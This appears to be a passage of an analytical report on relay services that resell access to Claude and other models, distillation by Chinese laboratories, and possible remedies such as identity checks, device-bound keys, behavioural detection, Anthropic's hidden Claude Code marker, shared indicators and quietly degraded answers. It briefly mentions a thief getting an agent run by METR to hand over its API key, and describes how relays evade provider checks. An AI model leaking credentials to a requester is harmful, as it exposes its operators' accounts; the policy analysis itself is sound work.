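The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend stronger identity checks in the advisory that accuses six Chinese companies of distillation. Anthropic's check takes a few minutes, so a broker only has to hire a stranger for that long. If Anthropic repeated the check every week, the broker would have to keep the stranger available.

The relay that split a $200 subscription among ten buyers at $25 each made $50 a month. If it paid about $10 to pass each check, the cheapest price on sale, one check would cut its profit to $40 in the first month, and weekly checks would cut it to $10. At the $20 that another shop charged, weekly checks would cost $80 a month and the relay would lose $30. It could restore its profit by charging each buyer $33, which is still only a sixth of the API price.

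More frequent checks would therefore make relays a little more expensive and increase demand for people hired to pass them. Some of those people would lose interest or change their phone numbers, so the relay would lose a few accounts. Even if the student in Manila passed every week, Anthropic would learn only that the student was still cooperating with the relay.

The checks would also burden honest customers. The web designer in Ohio would have to scan her face four times a month, and Persona, which runs Anthropic's checks, would hold more images of more people. Such collections sometimes leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at an outside support company might have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users.

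### Checks on whoever rents the servers

A relay needs a server as well as accounts, so cloud companies could also check who is behind it. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of every foreign customer. The proposal would have required them to identify the individuals who controlled a corporate customer or owned at least 25% of it, make their foreign resellers run similar checks, and report foreign customers training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

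No final rule appears to have followed. In January 2025 Donald Trump revoked the Biden order behind the reporting duty. The identity checks came from an order Trump signed in January 2021, so the government could still revive them.

The proposal covered services that let customers run software they choose. A relay operator who rented an American server would have had to identify themselves. The student in Manila probably would not, because a Claude account only gives access to a model that Anthropic has already set up. The rule also would not have covered a relay on a Singaporean company's server. It could still have helped with the 304 relays that Team Cymru found in one American cluster, since a verified name for whoever rented those servers might lead to an operator who can tell the buyers apart.

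US sanctions law already gives AI and cloud companies a reason to look past the customer's name. Legal 500's *Artificial Intelligence And OFAC Sanctions* (2026) advises them to ask who owns the customer, how the customer is paying and where the people who ultimately benefit from the service are, since a distributor in one country may be passing access to a user in a sanctioned one. The graduate student in Tehran who uses Claude through a relay raises this problem. But the United States has no general sanctions on China, so the law gives companies little reason to pursue the programmer in Chengdu or most of the relay trade.

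Banks have checked their customers for decades, and intermediaries still fool them. On October 1, 2026, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on A7, a network that it links to Russia. According to Legal 500's *When Sanctions Evasion Becomes An AML Problem* (2026), A7 has one of its agents appear as the paying company on a customer's documents. The bank sees one registered company paying another for real goods, but not the customer who wanted the payment. A cloud company that checked a relay's company papers could likewise miss the customers using the relay.

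### Keys that a thief can't reuse

Okta argues that AI providers should stop issuing keys that never expire. Instead, the customer's software would exchange an ID and a secret for a token that works for a short time and only for certain purposes. If the web designer published code containing such a token, the token would soon expire. The hacktivist who spent a month on keys from published software would probably have found mostly expired tokens.

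The secret is the weak point, because a thief who copies it can request new tokens. If the tokens had expired every hour, the thief who asked METR's agent for its key might have asked the agent again each hour until METR closed the server.

Binding the credential to a device protects better against copying. A chip in the customer's machine holds the secret and signs each request without releasing it, so a thief has to control the machine. This would also narrow an investigation, since the requests must have come through that machine.

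Okta, which sells passkey tools, also wants AI providers to require a passkey at sign-up. A passkey is a login credential stored on a phone or computer, which the owner unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN. Okta hasn't seen passkeys in any sign-up fraud it tracks, but fraudsters have had little reason to use them while so few services require them. Many password managers copy passkeys between devices and some let people share them, so Okta's claim that they can't be shared is too strong. Okta concedes that a passkey won't stop a determined human from opening an account.

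Better keys would do little about relays that use their own accounts, because the operator wants the credential on his server. They would mostly help customers like the web designer, since fewer strangers could act under her name. If she had sent the request about the hospital herself, she would also find it harder to blame a thief. Better keys would mean some extra work for customers who now paste a key into a script and forget about it.

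### Watching how accounts behave

A relay's account can show unusual usage even when its paperwork is in order. Besides round-the-clock use and subscriptions that reach their limits immediately, the agencies suggest checking the ratio of subscription use to API use and looking for accounts that send thousands or millions of requests on one topic.

Honest customers do some of these things too. A company comparing models may send one prompt in thousands of variations. Even distillation is sometimes legitimate, and CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, notes that some developers, including OpenAI, offer business customers tools for it. Such behaviour therefore justifies a closer look at an account but is weak evidence that its owner has done anything wrong.

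Anthropic went further with Claude Code, its programming tool, and hid a marker in the text the tool sends. According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*, from April 2026 the tool checked two things when a user connected through a proxy: whether the computer's clock was set to one of two Chinese time zones, and whether the proxy's address belonged to a Chinese domain or AI laboratory. It recorded the result by changing the date format and the apostrophe in "Today's date is". Users were unlikely to notice these changes, but Anthropic could read them.

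Putting the marker in the text was clever, because a relay replaces the buyer's account and network address but normally forwards the text. Anthropic could have learned that the programmer in Chengdu was in China even though the account and server suggested he was elsewhere, but it wouldn't have learned his name.

Okta describes the marker as a way to detect abuse "in Asian time zones", which is too broad. It also reports that Anthropic would remove the marker because it had developed other ways to detect abuse. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, similarly said in public that the marker was an experiment against unauthorised resellers and distillation, and that the team had since added stronger protections and had been meaning to remove it "for a while". But he said this after a Reddit user had exposed the marker and caused an outcry. Anthropic may well have had better methods by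 then, but the exposure probably explains why it removed the marker the next day.

The Reddit user objected that Anthropic had sent data about people's computers without telling them, and that a skilled attacker could easily get round the check. Anthropic had left the check out of the release notes and disguised its code. Malwarebytes, a security company, points out that developers give such tools access to their files and command line, so they need to know what the tools do in the background. Anthropic could have announced the check, as banks announce that they monitor payments. Resellers would then have known what to remove, but they found out anyway when the check was exposed.

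### Sharing what each company sees

A relay can spread its requests across Claude, GPT and Gemini, so each developer sees only part of the pattern. The agencies want developers, cloud companies and aggregators to share network addresses, domains, query volumes and timing. Informal sharing has already worked, as when a warning from OpenAI led Anthropic to a network of fake political posts in Kenya.

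SecureWorld notes that competing AI companies have no established way to do this routinely, and that the agencies don't say who would organise it or what legal protection the companies would get. Uren (2026) doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the government's plans would worry China's AI laboratories. Telling another company doesn't always lead to action either. Okta reported the seller Poison Claude to Cloudflare, which helps websites deliver their pages and hides where they are hosted. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the seller's main site, but by mid-July it had declined to act against a second address the seller used.

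The A7 case suggests one way to organise information sharing. The Treasury has proposed sending banks a list of A7's agents and their accounts through a secure portal, and forbidding transfers that involve them. In mid-October this was still a proposal. With a similar list of relay servers and payment accounts, AI companies would not have to decide whether to trust a competitor's accusation.

Mistakes would also spread between companies. If a criminal used a family's home router as a proxy, one company might list the family's IP address and several others might then lock the family out. Companies could reduce this risk by reviewing an account that matches the list before banning it, and by letting entries expire, since internet providers often reassign home IP addresses.

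### Quietly giving worse answers

The agencies also recommend altering the answers given to suspected distillers, a defence that doesn't identify anyone. Developers can give them shallower reasoning, reach the correct answer by a different route, vary the style, or switch them to a weaker model without telling them. The threshold for doing this matters, and reports of the advice differ on it. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, describes the altered answers as a response to "high-confidence" malicious requests, while Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* describes them as a response to "suspected" attempts.

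Suppose a developer has a million accounts and distillers control 1,000 of them. Its filter catches 900 of those and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 honest accounts, or 999 in total. More than half of the accounts that get worse answers would then belong to honest customers. If the filter wrongly flagged only one in 10,000, that share would fall to 10%. These numbers are invented, but any filter has this problem when most customers are honest.

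If the developer bans a customer by mistake, the customer knows and can appeal, but a customer who gets worse answers by mistake may just conclude that the model isn't very good. The NSA, CISA and FBI write that the Chinese companies have sophisticated systems for testing answers and detecting such defences, so the distillers may notice the worse answers before the web designer does.

The agencies want developers to tell AI safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model's answers, but a developer can do that only if it can identify those researchers and evaluators. If Anthropic had downgraded the accounts behind an honest relay that Wu and colleagues tested, the relay would have appeared dishonest.

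The main argument for secrecy is that a ban prompts a relay to move its buyers, whereas a quiet downgrade may leave them in place. The developer can then keep collecting metadata about them. That could help with attribution, provided that somebody reviews the evidence and restores service to people who turn out to be innocent.

Differential privacy, another suggested defence, adds controlled random noise to a model's outputs, which makes the model harder to copy. A developer that applied it to everyone wouldn't have to decide who was guilty, but every customer would get a slightly less accurate model.

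### Going after the resellers

*Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, *Lawfare*, 2026) argues that the resellers are breaking the law and that Washington has the tools to go after them. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* proposes using such tools in stages. The president would declare a national emergency over foreign misappropriation of American AI. The Treasury could then freeze the assets of people who run relay services for distillation campaigns, and of the researchers and executives involved, before imposing full sanctions on any laboratory.

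Legal action against relay operators would first require knowing who they are, and few of the operators that Zhang and colleagues examined had a verifiable identity. Many relays are also paid in yuan, so freezing assets in the United States might have little effect on them. But every relay that really sells Claude needs accounts with Anthropic or an American cloud company, and many rent American servers, so American courts can reach those accounts and servers.

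Restrictions on laboratories have worked poorly so far. The Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu in January 2025. The agencies say that by mid-2026 Zhipu had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Just Security notes that other listed Chinese companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks to carry on.

Criminal charges for unauthorised access might apply to the use of false credentials, but American prosecutors can rarely arrest anyone in China. China could retaliate against sanctions by restricting exports of critical minerals. In July 2026 Risky Business' *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* called the resale trade a "sophisticated and profitable market", and removing a few operators probably won't end it.

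Seizing a relay's records would help attribution more than punishing its operator. Records like those Storm-2139's relay kept in Virginia can connect a request to a buyer and a payment. Prosecutors could most easily identify the people who lent their faces for identity checks, because the developer has their documents, but the student in Manila knows nothing about buyer 305.

| Remedy | Does it identify the payer? | The actual user? | Whoever decided to act? |
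|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Only the account's named holder, who may not be paying | Only if the holder uses the account | No |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Usually whoever rents the server, unless that is a front | Rarely | No |
| Short-lived or device-bound keys | They make the existing record more reliable | Device-bound keys narrow it to one machine | No |
| Detection by behaviour | It groups accounts, usually without a name | Sometimes, if metadata gives the user away | Sometimes, if the orders are in the text |
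| Sharing indicators | Sometimes, if another company knows the payer | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Seizing a relay's records | Often the buyer's payment account | Sometimes | Rarely, without the buyer's machine |
| Altered answers | No | No | No |

### The case against regional bans

Many relay buyers need to hide only their location. Osawa, in *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*, describes the co-founder of a Beijing start-up who lost access to Claude Code shortly after Anthropic announced its identity checks. He didn't know whether the two events were connected. Proving who he was wouldn't have helped, because his true location was the reason for excluding him.

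Critics can therefore argue that the bans create many of the false records that investigators struggle with. Suppose a relay has 1,000 buyers, five of them criminals. If 900 of the honest buyers could open accounts in their own names and did, the share of criminals among the remaining buyers would rise from 0.5% to 5%, and traffic from the relay would be much better evidence of bad intent.

Price weakens this argument. Someone who can buy Claude for a tenth of the official price may not switch to an official account just because Anthropic allows it. Wu and colleagues found many relays with English websites that take cards, and many of those relays' customers could presumably sign up directly. Ending the bans would shrink the relay trade, but nobody knows by how much.

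Companies offer a better test, because developers already apply different rules to them. Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to China's army, but US export law allowed the sales. Google permits such customers in Singapore and Hong Kong if they don't distill its models, and OpenAI accepts some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its rules. Anthropic refuses any company whose majority owners are in China.

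The Atlantic Council treats these sales as a gap in American controls, but they also make usage easier to attribute. A subsidiary that may sign up openly has less reason to use a shell company, so the developer knows whom to suspend. In 2026, OpenAI suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation. But having the customer's real name didn't prevent the suspected distillation, and a company that planned to distill could use an account in its own name for ordinary work and a relay for distillation.

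Anthropic defends its rule partly by pointing out that Chinese firms can be forced to help their government. It also argues that distillation lets these firms escape the effect of American chip controls, and that people then mistake the copied abilities for proof that the controls don't work. Both arguments are strongest for large companies. They give little reason to refuse a graduate student or someone fixing a bug in a shopping app, except that Anthropic can't easily tell such users from a laboratory's staff.

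### Models that keep no central record

People who can't or don't want to pass the checks can also download an open-weight model, whose files the developer publishes for anyone to run. Chinese companies make many of the best ones. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the tokens processed on OpenRouter, a large aggregator, and that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed a billion downloads.

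These figures don't show that identity checks drove people away, because Chinese models are also cheaper and most customers of OpenAI and Anthropic don't go through OpenRouter. Most of this use could still be traced, because OpenRouter's customers send their requests to companies that host the models and can keep logs.

Fear of losing access is a more direct reason to leave. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026 because of an order the Commerce Department sent in an unpublished letter. At a summit that month, President Macron of France warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that depend on them. A European company that took this risk seriously might keep a downloaded model as a backup, even if its staff had never faced an identity check.

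The models that people can download are slightly weaker. In July the US government's AI evaluators judged GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, comparable overall to a Claude model released about six months earlier. Someone planning a break-in might accept that gap in return for privacy. If buyer 305 ran such a model on a computer at home in Toronto, no AI developer or relay would have a record of the request about the hospital, so the police would have to find the computer to look for one.
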